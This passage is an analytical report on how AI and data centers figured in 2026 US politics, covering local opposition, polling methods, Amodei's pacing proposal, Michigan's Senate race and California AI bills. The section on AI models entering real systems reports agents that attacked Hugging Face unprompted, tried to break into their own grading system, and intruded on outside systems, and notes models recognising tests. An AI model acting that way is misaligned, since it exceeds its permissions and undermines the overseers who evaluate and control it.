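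The focus groups suggest that people disliked what data centers were for, as well as nuisances such as noise. Mills reports that Brent Buchanan, a Republican pollster, heard participants call data centers "soulless" places where "nobody actually works". Some wondered whether the centers would expand surveillance. When participants were told that data centers help run GPS navigation and Netflix, they answered that those services already worked well and asked why anyone needed more. These are one pollster's recollections, though, and focus groups are too small to show how common such views are.

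Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, observed that places that voted for restrictions differed little by party. That makes it hard to treat the votes as a protest against Trump, but the other explanations remain possible, because Republicans and Democrats can share a dislike of noise or a distrust of AI. The reasons are also unclear in an Ohio poll from October, in which 71% favored a temporary ban on new data centers, as Trapnell reports. Most of those people cannot have had a project next door, but they could still want a ban to protect their own bills, because electricity costs spread across a whole region.

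Persily thought the complaints about bills and water were reasonable, and that wider anxiety about AI also affected how people saw the data centers. The two explanations together fit the evidence better than either alone. Local concerns about bills and water explain where the fights began, while distrust of AI and the companies behind it helps explain why the usual arguments for development persuaded so few people.

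Defenders of data centers emphasized the economic benefits. Trump said any mayor or governor should want one because the jobs and taxes were "just enormous". Building trades unions, whose members work on many of the projects, sent people to council meetings to defend them, and union leaders said membership was growing faster than ever. Governing reported that when Monterey Park, California, voted to ban data centers, an official of the industry's Data Center Coalition warned that the area was now "closed for business" for other large projects too. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, opposed a national ban because some regions need the investment.

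But most of the jobs end when construction does, and many states had given up part of the tax revenue to attract the projects. The town where a data center is built collects property tax from it, while the effect on power prices also reaches people elsewhere who get none of that money.

The economic case did win in Clarksville, Arkansas, on December 1, 2026, when voters upheld up to $55 billion in bonds for a data center (Platt, 2026, *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town*). Under the plan, companies lease the project from the town and make agreed payments in place of taxes. Construction had already started, and McCauley notes that the vote was on the financing, not directly on whether the data center would go ahead. Residents may have voted for the financing because they expected the data center to be built anyway and wanted the payments.

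## Summer and autumn 2026: loss of control becomes a campaign message in the US

Opponents of data centers mostly talked about bills, water and farmland. By September 2026, some candidates were also warning that companies could lose control of the AI running in them. Abdul El-Sayed, a progressive Democrat in Michigan, campaigned for a permanent ban on superintelligence and won a seat in the US Senate. His victory is weak evidence that the warning won votes, partly because his Republican opponent had also called for slower AI development. Three months before making that call, the opponent had dismissed such concerns as "fearmongering", and his change of position is better evidence that the message was gaining support.

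### From open letters to a Senate primary

Specialists had warned of this danger for years. In March 2023, an open letter asked AI companies to stop training their most powerful models for six months. Two months later, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and hundreds of researchers signed a one-sentence statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. The 2024 presidential campaigns largely ignored the subject. In October 2025, a third appeal called for a ban on superintelligence until the public supported it and scientists broadly agreed that it was safe. Its signatories included Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist.

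Safety groups then tried to reach people who do not read open letters. In April 2026, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a gathering in Berkeley, California, for people who made online videos about romance novels, climate change and tech tips. Speakers advised them on spreading the message that rogue AI could wipe out humankind.

By early June, before the summer's most alarming news, AI regulation was already a flashpoint in Michigan's Democratic Senate primary, according to *Abdul El-Sayed calls for public ownership of AI* (Gibbons, 2026). El-Sayed wanted the public to own part of the AI companies and spoke of a risk of "human demise", while his rivals proposed guardrails.

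### AI models enter real computer systems

In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers. Nobody had asked them to, and the targets were unrelated to their task. They also tried to break into the system that graded their performance.

Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. Meta and Google confirmed similar intrusions.

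Nobody was hurt and the Hugging Face attack did little economic damage. But the incidents gave politicians a list of real events that the companies had confirmed, which the open letters had lacked. El-Sayed's campaign later added to it OpenAI agents that had meddled with the websites of three US government bodies, and agents that had hacked Australia's public health system. Hashim and Irwin argue that the incidents and the backlash made some of the industry's political positions untenable, such as overriding state AI laws without an equivalent federal standard.

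### Amodei's proposal to pace the frontier

On September 12, Amodei (2026) called on the industry in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to make AI more capable at a slower rate. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the start of the summer because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. His second was the Hugging Face attack. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could hijack computers to take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

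He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier AI company gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its rivals.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, despite the difficulty of verifying compliance.

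Amodei said a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models then available were too weak to reveal much about the dangers of stronger ones. He thought that by 2026 researchers could learn enough from existing models to make good use of an extra year or two.

Altman and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also develops AI, agreed with him that weekend. Musk's whole reply was "Dario is right" (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic*). Altman later said that pacing did not mean stopping and that progress would still be rapid. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, thought pacing was inadequate. He warned that models were becoming so good at recognizing tests that developers were losing the ability to learn how the models would behave unobserved.

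### Trump, Vance and Sacks reply

President Trump answered on September 14 with a series of social media posts. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026) reports that he called the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity a "HOAX" and compared it to warnings about climate change. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Reuters' *Trump says there is a ‘sick conspiracy’ against AI, data centers* (2026) reports that he said the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies and that only China was happy about the "conspiracy".

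Trump also took credit for stopping Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things, which is hard to reconcile with calling the danger a hoax. His administration had temporarily banned one of the company's advanced models. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, agreed with Trump by phone during a podcast recording that there was too much alarm about AI.

Vice President JD Vance took the danger more seriously but did not want the government to regulate it. He said companies that thought they were building Frankenstein should not ask for regulation, because "number one, you should stop". David Sacks, the investor who became Trump's AI adviser in 2025, told Amodei and Altman to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission".

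Candidates and officials who all spoke of slowing down therefore wanted different things:

| Position | Who took it | What would happen to frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | Trump | Development continues under existing laws |
| Voluntary restraint | Vance, Sacks | Companies slow down or stop by themselves if they are worried |
| Pacing | Amodei, Altman, Musk | Models improve more slowly while outside evaluators check them |
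| Pause and ban | Sanders, El-Sayed | Advanced development stops until safety rules exist, and superintelligence stays illegal |

Some Republicans in close races departed from Trump's message within days. Senator Susan Collins of Maine said the best approach would balance AI's promise with its risks. Mike Rogers, El-Sayed's opponent, went further and said "we must slow down development of AI". These statements could appeal to worried voters without committing either candidate to a particular law.

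Alarm about AI also crossed party lines outside Congress. Sanders and Bannon agreed that unchecked AI was dangerous and that Washington was moving too slowly, according to *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon find rare common ground* (Barrett, 2026). Former president Barack Obama wrote that "voluntary standards made by a handful of tech companies won’t be enough". Trump blamed Democrats for the backlash against AI, but 47% of Republicans opposed data centers in a poll from that week, cited in *Trump's AI Force, and the hoax claim that fails* (Stan, 2026).

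The administration soon began to study the danger that Trump had denied. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that in early October the White House presented a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. At its first meeting, the force commissioned a report on AI risks, including the control of models, and told an official to create a system for reporting incidents. Representative Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House committee responsible for much AI legislation, said he supported a kill switch for models that "go rogue".

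### Were the warnings sincere?

Sacks suspected Amodei and Altman of seeking regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to serve itself. Large companies can afford lawyers and safety teams that a small competitor cannot, so strict rules may protect them. Trump argued almost the opposite, asking when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them if the government enforced it strongly. The two claims cannot both be true of the same rules, though weak rules might enrich the companies and strong ones might ruin them.

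Critics of the industry also distrusted the proposal. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but objected to letting AI companies regulate themselves. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow down and was preparing to sell shares to the public. This is a reason for someone other than Anthropic to write the rules, but it does not show that the danger is invented. People who accept Karpf's objection may want stricter rules than Amodei does.

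A weakness of Sacks' advice to slow down voluntarily is that a company may do better by racing, whatever its rival does. Suppose two companies each give 2 points to the outcome where both race and 3 to the one where both slow down, which is safer. If only one slows down, it gets 1 point because it loses customers, and its rival gets 4. Racing then gives each company 4 points instead of 3 if its rival slows down, and 2 instead of 1 if its rival races. So both race and get 2 points each, although both would have preferred the joint slowdown.

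An agreement could solve this, but competition law restricts deals between rivals to limit output. Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. Sacks could still answer that the leading companies can slow down a little without losing their lead. Anthropic carried out part of its plan alone in October, when it gave six staff members of METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access similar to an employee's.

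Sacks also suggested that the warnings might be "an election-season psyop". The essay appeared 52 days before the election, and Anthropic had given $20 million to a safety group active in the election. But the Hugging Face attack had happened in July, and Musk's agreement makes a plot to help Democrats unlikely. He was by far the largest donor in the 2026 elections, giving more than $400 million, and his network supported Republicans, including Rogers.

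An older objection is that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. After the 2023 letter, the researchers Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues replied that it ignored the exploitation of workers, the taking of data without permission and the concentration of power in a few companies. In 2025, the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published survey experiments that tested part of this objection with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants who read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat became more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation.

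The experiments answer the objection as it applies to public concern, but they don't show whether a legislature with limited time would neglect present harms while debating superintelligence. El-Sayed included both present harms and superintelligence in his program.

### Abdul El-Sayed in Michigan

El-Sayed, a former health director of Wayne County, published three AI platforms in ten months. The last two are *First, Do No Harm* and *AI Under Control* (both Abdul for U.S. Senate, 2026).

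| 2026 | Diagnosis | Main responses |
|---|---|---|
| January | Communities have too little say over data centers | Rights to know what companies are building, control it and share the benefits |
| June | A few companies control AI and its profits, and workers may lose their jobs | Half public ownership, a publicly chosen majority on company boards, a yearly payment to every American, a tax on automation |
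| October | Companies could lose control of AI | A pause on frontier AI, a permanent ban on superintelligence and recursive self-improvement, a kill switch, a new safety agency |

The June platform revived ideas from the campaigns of Benoît Hamon and Andrew Yang. Profits from the public's half of the AI companies would fund the yearly payment, so its size would depend on how well the companies did. The automation tax would charge firms according to how many workers' labor the AI replaced. Hamon's version avoided that calculation by taxing all value added. El-Sayed would spend the tax revenue on education, longer unemployment benefits and insurance for workers who had to take a lower-paid job.

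The June platform also said that AI could destroy people "economically, socially, politically, and physically", so his interest in safety predated the summer's incidents. On September 11, the day before Amodei's essay, he spoke to students at Michigan State University about AI's "existential risk" (Roth, 2026, *El-Sayed says students want restrictions on 'existential risk' of AI*). But his main proposal was still to regulate AI companies like public utilities, with partial public ownership.

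By October 13 El-Sayed was calling AI "the existential crisis of our time". His new platform built on the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Sanders had presented that bill three weeks earlier, and the Associated Press' *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) takes its title from what he said then. El-Sayed went further than the bill in some respects. Developers would have to tell the government within 24 hours if a system escaped its test environment, gained unauthorized access or deceived its testers. They would also hold regular drills to prove that they could shut their systems down, and data center operators would have to cut off access on a lawful order.

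The platform is unclear about when the pause would end. One passage requires guardrails that eliminate all risks to human safety, a standard no technology could meet. Under another, the pause would last until real safety rules and enforcement exist and independent scientists certify that AI is safe, which might be possible. The platform also cites odds "as high as 10%" that AI could end humanity within a decade. Such a number is a judgment, because there are no past cases to calculate it from.

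Rogers moved toward his opponent's position during the campaign. In June he dismissed concerns about AI as fearmongering. On August 20 he supported a "pause" on building data centers (Cama, 2026, *Republican Mike Rogers backs Michigan data center moratorium*), and in September he called for slower AI development. In October El-Sayed was still attacking him for the June remark and for investing up to $2.6 million in companies that stood to benefit from AI. Rogers would have had little reason to contradict his party's president twice if he had thought few voters cared. He may also have changed his mind because of the same incidents that alarmed other people.

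El-Sayed won on November 3 (Associated Press, *Abdul El-Sayed defeats Mike Rogers in Michigan U.S. Senate race*, 2026), keeping a seat that Democrats had held since 1979. Mesa (2026), in *Abdul El-Sayed beats Mike Rogers, becoming first Muslim senator, Fox News projects*, describes Israel as the central issue in the race. Two days before the vote, Democratic representative Haley Stevens withdrew her support for El-Sayed and endorsed Rogers.

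The polls do not suggest that the AI message gave El-Sayed an unusual advantage. He led by 4.9 points in the final polling average, 49.8% to 44.9%, while Democrats had led by 12 points in a national Quinnipiac University poll about five weeks before the election. The dispute over Israel could have lost him votes that his AI platform won back, but the two effects cannot be separated in a single race.

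### Other races

Another Democrat, Will Lawrence, ran on the issue in Michigan's 7th district. He tried to use unease about the pace of AI development against Republican representative Tom Barrett, according to CBS News' *AI fears are fueling progressive Democrat's campaign in Michigan's 7th Congressional District*.

In a public radio discussion on September 18, *AI enters the chat; Poll results reveal surprises*, Mauk, Saldin and Larson (2026) called the dangers of unregulated AI a focal point of the campaign in Montana. In October the safety group Guardrails Alliance began advertising against Aaron Flint, the Republican candidate in the state's western district, whom Leading the Future supported. *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates* (Curi, 2026) reports that the group also opposed a Republican in Arizona and a Democratic congressman in California.

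### What the polls on AI danger measured

Hashim and colleagues cite several striking poll results from September 2026, but without sample sizes or interview dates.

| Result | What respondents believed or supported | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 63% | There is at least a moderate risk that AI "will destroy humanity" | Politico, September 16 |
| 60% | AI executives are "telling the truth about real dangers" | Sponsor not named |
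| 60% | Slower AI development "to make sure it is safe", at the cost of letting China get ahead | Sponsor not named |
| 80% | It is somewhat or very likely that AI will cause mass unemployment | David Shor, a Democratic pollster |

Sampling error is probably not the main problem. If a poll questioned 1,000 people chosen at random, the margin of error on a result of 60% would be:

1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 1,000) ≈ 0.03

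That is three percentage points, too little to turn the majority into a minority. The wording of a question can matter much more. In an American experiment Donald Rugg published in 1941, 54% of people with an opinion would "forbid" speeches against democracy, but 75% would not "allow" them. The two answers mean the same thing in practice, but "forbid" sounds harsher. Support for slowing AI down is likewise a poor guide to support for a ban.

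The 63% combines people with very different beliefs. "Moderate" has no fixed meaning, and someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in fifty might call it moderate because the loss would be so great. At the other end, 17% of both Trump and Harris voters said the destruction of humanity was "almost certain to happen". Few of them can have meant this as they would a forecast about their own lives, since AI ranked only 22nd among voters' most important issues that month. The equal shares are more informative, because they suggest that this fear did not follow party loyalty.

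The question about China is tougher than it looks because it mentions the drawback of slowing down that Trump emphasized, and 60% still accepted it. The phrase "to make sure it is safe" does make slowing down sound attractive, since hardly anyone favors unsafe AI. Fewer people might have accepted the drawback if the question had mentioned Chinese weapons or lost American jobs.

A sponsor can influence a poll's result by asking about hacking attacks first, so that people have them in mind when they reach the question on regulation, or by publishing only the answers that help its cause. This makes the two results without a named sponsor harder to trust. Shor published the 80% figure but also AI's low ranking among voters' concerns, which an advocate for AI regulation would have had reason to leave out.

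### Testing safety against jobs, children and bills

A message test comes closer than any of these polls to showing which warning would change a vote. Researchers randomly divide voters into groups, show each group a different message, such as one about loss of control, jobs, children's safety or electricity bills, and then ask everyone how they will vote. Because the groups are random, differences between their answers are likely to come from the messages.

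Such tests need very large samples because one message rarely changes many people's minds. With 1,000 voters in each group and a close race, the difference between two groups has a margin of error of about 4.4 points. To reduce it to one point, a campaign would need around 19,000 voters per group. Campaigns usually keep the results secret so that opponents cannot use them.

The two largest networks, Leading the Future and Public First, could both afford extensive testing, and both mostly avoided AI in their advertisements, which may indicate that they expected other messages to win more votes. Smaller groups did advertise on AI. Curi (2026), in *Three questions that will define AI's political power*, reports that Guardrails Alliance advertised on candidates' AI positions in four states, and that the Democratic group Tomorrow Together attacked Republicans' AI records in Michigan, Wisconsin,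 Arizona and Pennsylvania. These groups wanted to make AI a campaign issue, so they had a reason to advertise on it even if another message would have won more votes.

Hoes and Gilardi's experiments also suggest that loss of control is not the most persuasive warning. Participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than existential ones, though they answered before the incidents of 2026.

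### Why affordability still came first

Obama, Sanders and Bannon urged their parties to give AI more attention, but Democratic strategists continued to put the cost of living first. Voters ranked it far above AI, and by October the Democrats had an 11-point lead on it. Many voters trusted neither party on AI.

Loss of control is also an easier issue for an opponent to neutralize than high prices. Rogers needed only one sentence to say that AI should slow down, and voters would have had to compare the two platforms in detail to see how far apart the candidates remained. A Republican could not escape blame for high prices as easily while the party held the presidency and both houses of Congress.

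Some Democrats also presented AI as an economic issue. In October, Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona proposed a public jobs program for people who lost their jobs to AI. Even El-Sayed, who called AI the most important issue as Election Day approached, connected it to jobs and affordability.

Safety advocates nevertheless found the election encouraging. On November 13 Politico reported that Brad Carson, who co-leads Public First, was likely to run for president, according to Political Wire's *Leading AI Safety Advocate Likely to Run for President* (2026). Politico linked the advocates' confidence to Democrats who had won while campaigning on data centers and distrust of large technology companies. Most of those candidates had not campaigned on the risk that AI might escape human control.

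## November 2026: how much AI moved votes

Democrats won both houses of Congress on November 3, 2026, by margins too large for AI alone to explain. They took at least 259 of the 435 House seats, the largest majority since 1990, according to ABC News' *Democrats clinch a historic House majority of at least 259 seats* (2026). They won the national House vote by 56% to 42% and gained nine Senate seats. The next day, Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) argued that an electorate opposed to data centers had punished Trump and his party. Polls suggest that very few people voted mainly on AI or data centers, though even a small number of voters can decide a close race.

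### Where AI ranked among voters' concerns

When a New York Times/Siena poll in October asked people to name the most important issue in deciding their vote, fewer than 0.5% named AI or data centers, which tied for 19th place, while 22% named the economy (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *Was this the AI election?*, 2026). Other pollsters asked different questions and mostly got slightly higher figures. One of these pollsters was TrueDot.ai, whose survey OpenAI paid for (Lundry, *Data Center Doldrums*, 2026).

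| Poll, 2026 | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York Times/Siena, October | Most important issue in deciding the vote, in people's own words | AI or data centers: under 0.5%, joint 19th |
| Reuters/Ipsos, October | Most important problem facing the US today, from a list | AI: 3% |
| NBC News, October | Most important issue facing the country | AI data centers: 3% |
| TrueDot.ai, October | Most important issue in the vote, from a list of 15 | Data centers: 3%, 14th |
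| Cygnal, after the election | What drove the vote, from a list | AI: 1%, last |
| David Shor, September | Ranking of voters' most important issues | AI: 22nd |

OpenAI had reason to welcome a low figure, but Reuters/Ipsos and NBC News found the same 3%. Shor's ranking is harder to interpret because AI's rank depends on how finely the pollster divides the other issues. If a list splits the cost of living into inflation, grocery prices and housing costs, AI can rank two places lower even if voters care about it just as much.

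The Times/Siena question was open, so people answered in their own words instead of choosing from a list, as they would in a closed question. This difference can change the results a lot. In an American experiment that Howard Schuman and Jacqueline Scott published in 1987, about 2% of people who were asked an open question about the country's most important problem named the energy shortage, the quality of public schools, legalized abortion or pollution. When the question listed those four and invited people to name another problem if they preferred, 60% chose one of the four.

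A poll that asks people to name an issue in their own words can miss AI's influence on those who say "prices" but are thinking of a data center. Listing AI as an option can overstate its influence by suggesting an issue they had not considered. But even when Cygnal listed AI, only 1% chose it.

AI ranked above crime, gun policy and racism in the Times/Siena poll of battleground states. But fewer than 1% of respondents named AI, so the ranking mostly shows that hardly anyone named the other three either. Reason puts the low figures in better context by noting that nobody would have called data centers their top issue in 2024.

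### Why exit polls made AI look more important

In NBC News' exit poll, 56% of voters said AI and data centers were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, including 23% who said crucial. In the AP Voter Poll, about one in four called AI data centers crucial. These figures are much higher than those in the issue rankings because voters could call any number of issues crucial or major. In the NBC poll, 90% gave one of those ratings to government corruption, 89% to the cost of living, 74% to the war in Iran and 73% to immigration enforcement.

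TrueDot.ai tested the effect of such questions by randomly splitting its sample of 1,952 registered voters in half. It asked one half how strongly the candidates' data center positions had affected their choice, and 57% answered "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and asked how much only if they said yes. In that half, 33% said data centers had influenced their vote. Many people apparently say an issue affected their vote when a pollster assumes it did, but not when the pollster first asks whether it did.

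CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most voters who opposed a data center in their community backed Democrats. That majority would exist even if data centers had changed nobody's vote, because 87% of Democrats in the CBS exit poll were opposed, compared with 62% of Republicans. If 100 voters included 56 Democrats and 42 Republicans who all voted for their own party, about 49 of the Democrats and 26 of the Republicans would oppose a local data center, so almost two-thirds of these opponents would vote Democratic.

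Opponents of data centers won nearly all of that day's local ballot contests, despite the low rankings. Voters decide a ballot measure on a single subject but weigh many when they vote for Congress. People also object more strongly to data centers near their homes. Lundry cites a Stockton University poll in which New Jersey voters split 40% to 40% on data centers nationally, while 52% opposed them in the state and 65% in their own town.

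### What the campaigns did

Campaign spending is better evidence that AI mattered. In spring, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) found that 6% of the senior congressional staff surveyed expected AI and data centers to be among voters' three most important issues, compared with 93% for the cost of living. By October, technology and AI ranked sixth among topics in Democratic advertising by spending, just behind foreign policy and ahead of crime, according to a Washington Post analysis cited by Hashim and colleagues. The category is broader than AI, so the ranking somewhat overstates AI's own place.

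The Democrats' House campaign committee also recommended the subject. A party may not coordinate its messages privately with super PACs, so it posts advice on public web pages, often in a red box, where friendly groups can find it. The committee's advice mentioned AI and data centers in almost half of the key battleground races, according to Tech Oversight, a group that campaigns for stricter rules on technology companies and wanted AI to be an election issue. Parties can afford private polling, so the committee probably had some evidence that the message worked.

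Much of this advice concerned money, including a recommendation that groups attack Republicans for backing a bill that would give data center developers $80 billion in tax breaks. A voter could be angry about the tax breaks without having an opinion on AI. Fewer advertisements were about the technology itself. One in Montana featured the safety researcher Paul Christiano warning that AI might cause human extinction, and Florida's Republican attorney general, James Uthmeier, advertised his lawsuit against OpenAI.

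Several candidates changed position, including Mike Rogers in Michigan and Governor Greg Abbott in Texas, presumably because they feared losing votes. Mills reports that Andrew Mamo, the Democratic adviser, interpreted Abbott's change this way but acknowledged that he had not seen the governor's private polling. Once both candidates oppose data centers, the election result may also no longer reflect how much the issue matters to voters.

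Reason uses this argument to explain a finding that Democrats who featured data centers prominently in their advertising tended to do worse than other Democrats. Another possible explanation is that candidates in difficult seats were more willing to try a new message. The finding comes from a social media post, and Reason gives no figures for it. But shortly before the election, campaign staff in both parties told the New York Post that messages against data centers were performing poorly.

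### Newsweek's defeated "boosters"

Newsweek's scorecard rated every member of Congress from 1, an AI skeptic, to 5, an AI booster, based on their votes and public statements. Of the first 15 House Republicans known to have lost, 13 were boosters. Newsweek does not report the share of boosters among all House Republicans, so this count doesn't show whether boosters were more likely to lose.

If being a booster made no difference to whether a Republican lost, the chance that at least 13 of 15 losers were boosters would depend on how common boosters were among House Republicans. The chance would be about 3% if 60% were boosters, 13% if 70% were, and 40% if 80% were. Newsweek reports that Republicans in Congress averaged 3.64 on data centers, against 1.97 for Democrats. The Republican average is above the midpoint, which suggests that support for data centers was common in the party, but it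 doesn't show how common.

Republicans in close seats would be a better comparison, because those in safe seats seldom lose, whatever they think about AI. If 50 Republicans held close seats, 40 of them boosters, and 60% of each group lost, the losers would be 24 boosters and 6 others. Boosters would make up 80% of the losers, although they were no more likely to lose than the others.

At least five of the 13 were in serious danger of losing anyway. Gabe Evans, Mariannette Miller-Meeks, Rob Bresnahan, Ryan Mackenzie and Scott Perry had won by less than two points in 2024. The national House vote then moved almost 17 points, from a Republican lead of 2.6 to a Democratic lead of 14.2.

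The 15 were also fewer than half of the House Republicans who lost to Democrats, a group that numbered roughly 35 after states had counted more votes. No House Democrat lost to a Republican, so any trait common among House Republicans was bound to be common among the members who lost.

Newsweek reported that two of the five defeated Republican senators, "or 60 percent", had booster scores, but two of five is 40%. The 60% seems to include Darline Graham of South Carolina, whom the article mentions for the AI money behind her, not for her score. One of the two named boosters, Ashley Hinson of Iowa, was a House member running for an open Senate seat, so Jon Husted of Ohio is the only defeated sitting senator whom the article identifies as a booster.

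### A small group of intense voters

Brad Carson of the safety network Public First argued that politics is about "stitching together intense voters", even if there are few of them. Hashim and colleagues compare AI to gun safety and abortion, which have never been among most voters' top five issues but have enough single-issue voters to swing elections.

Suppose 1% of voters decide on AI alone, and 80% of them choose the Democrat. The Democrat receives 0.8 points from this group and the Republican 0.2, a difference of 0.6 points. This is the issue's full effect only if the same people would otherwise have split evenly. More generally:

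change in the margin = 2 × s × (p − q)

Here s is the share of voters who decide on AI, p is the share of them who vote Democratic, and q is the share of them who would have voted Democratic without the issue. With s at 1%, p at 80% and q at 50%, the change is 0.6 points. If q is 70% instead, the change is 0.2 points.

The table shows how many people would have had to base their vote on AI for the issue to account for a Democrat's whole lead, assuming they split 80 to 20 for the Democrat instead of evenly.

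| Race | Democratic lead | Share of voters needed |
|---|---|---|
| Minnesota's 1st House district | About 0.1 points | 0.2% |
| Mississippi, Senate | 0.8 points | 1.4% |
| South Carolina, Senate | 4.5 points | 7.5% |
| Ohio, Senate | 5.3 points | 8.9% |
| Michigan, Senate | 7.1 points | 11.9% |

In Minnesota's 1st district, the Democrat Jake Johnson led the Republican incumbent, Brad Finstad, by 324 votes when a recount began on November 30, according to Skinner (2026) in *Democrats may still win 3 more House seats*. If about 300,000 people voted there, 0.6 points would be 1,800 votes, more than five times the lead. Johnson had also campaigned on data centers, and a photograph in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) shows his billboard reading "We need lower prices, not data centers." But with a lead this small, almost anything that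 changed a few hundred votes could have decided the race.

AI almost certainly did not decide which party controls Congress. Even if 3% of voters, the highest share in the issue polls, had based their vote on AI, the effect would have been 1.8 points. Mississippi is the only Senate seat the Democrats won by less than that. They and their independent allies finished with 56 seats and would have controlled the Senate without it. To lose the House, the Democrats would have had to lose more than 40 of the seats they won.

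The 80-20 split is an assumption, and ordinary polls are too small to test it. In a poll of 2,000 people, 1% is 20 people, and if 80% of them said they were voting Democratic, the margin of error would be about 18 points. Some people who care intensely about AI are on the other side, such as construction workers who want data centers built.

### Anger about costs, corruption and control

Several observers take the middle view that AI mattered because it added to anger voters already felt. Lundry calls 2026 an affordability election and data centers the part of it voters could see. A town can also vote down a data center, which it can't do with grocery prices.

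Voters' views on data centers support this. When TrueDot.ai asked voters what worried them about data centers, 23% chose higher electricity bills, 15% strain on the grid, 13% water use and 15% harm from AI itself. The Massachusetts researchers who wrote the Talking Points Memo article got different answers to an open question in August, when 28% of their 1,000 respondents mentioned the environment and 15% their quality of life. The researchers suggest that ties to an unpopular industry may have hurt Republicans, but they did not measure whether anyone changed their vote.

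Larry Huynh, a Democratic consultant who works on AI, told Newsweek that people saw developers getting tax breaks while their own bills rose, and concluded that the companies had "worked the system". Voters who believed this could have told pollsters their main issue was corruption. AI came last among the things that drove people's votes in Cygnal's survey, but when asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, people put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies.

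Mamo said voters in the campaigns he advised felt that the world was changing faster and slipping out of their control, rather than being angry about any one thing AI had done. TrueDot.ai found something similar, with more voters saying that "politicians aren't listening" had affected their vote (28%) than citing the data centers themselves (23%).

This is the most plausible account of AI's role in the election, but it is hard to disprove. If a vote about prices can count as partly a vote about AI, almost any Democratic victory in 2026 fits the account. Supporting it would require evidence that AI added to anger that would have hurt Republicans anyway.

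### Separating AI from the national swing

*Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?* (Aronoff, 2026) points to New Jersey's 2nd district, where a Democrat unexpectedly beat the Republican congressman Jeff Van Drew. Van Drew had won by about 17 points in 2024. The national House vote moved toward Democrats by about the same amount, so an average swing would have put his seat at risk even if data centers had no effect.

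South Carolina is a similar test, because Annie Andrews built so much of her Senate campaign on data centers. Trump won the state by about 18 points in 2024 and Andrews won it by 4.5, a shift of about 22 points toward the Democrats. By the same measure, the shift was about 23 points in North Carolina, 24 in Mississippi, 20 in Georgia, and 17 in Ohio, where Sherrod Brown attacked Husted over data centers. Candidates and states differ in many other ways, but these figures suggest that Andrews' message had little effect on her result, unless data centers helped Democrats just as much in the other Southern states.

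NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026) reports that Democrats had a 21-point advantage on AI data centers among battleground voters in a poll Hart Research conducted for the campaign group Climate Power. Polls before the election had differed on which party had the advantage on AI, so this could be a sign that Democrats were beginning to gain one on at least part of the issue. But a party that wins by 14 points will lead on many issues, so the lead on data centers would mean more if it were larger than the party's lead on subjects that hardly featured in the campaign.

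Results from individual precincts would allow a better test. Suppose precincts near a proposed data center moved 20 points toward the Democrats between 2024 and 2026, and similar precincts elsewhere moved 17. The three-point difference would be an estimate of the local effect. It would not capture the effect on voters who live far from any site but pay higher electricity bills because of data centers, so researchers would also need to compare places where prices rose by different amounts.

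To find out whether distrust of AI affected votes independently of rising bills, researchers would need a panel survey, which questions the same people several times. They could compare people who had voted the same way in 2024, held similar views of Trump and had similar increases in their bills. If those who became more worried about AI then left the Republicans more often than the rest, distrust of AI probably moved some votes.

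## 2024 to 2026: what election pressure did to US AI law

Few Americans voted mainly on AI in 2026, but politicians had to take positions before they knew that. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models. In November 2026 a report he had commissioned recommended giving the state the power to order a shutdown. Fear of voters and donors explains part of this change, but the technology had also changed, and companies had lobbied against frontier AI bills before AI super PACs existed.

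### California's SB 1047 and SB 53

State senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, hire an outside auditor every year, be able to shut the model down, and take reasonable care to keep it from causing mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage.

In August 2024 Wiener gave up a proposed state agency and criminal penalties for lying to the government. He also limited most lawsuits to harm that had already happened or was imminent. Anthropic then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed it. So did several California Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, who called it "well-intentioned but ill informed". Both houses of the state legislature passed the bill by wide margins.

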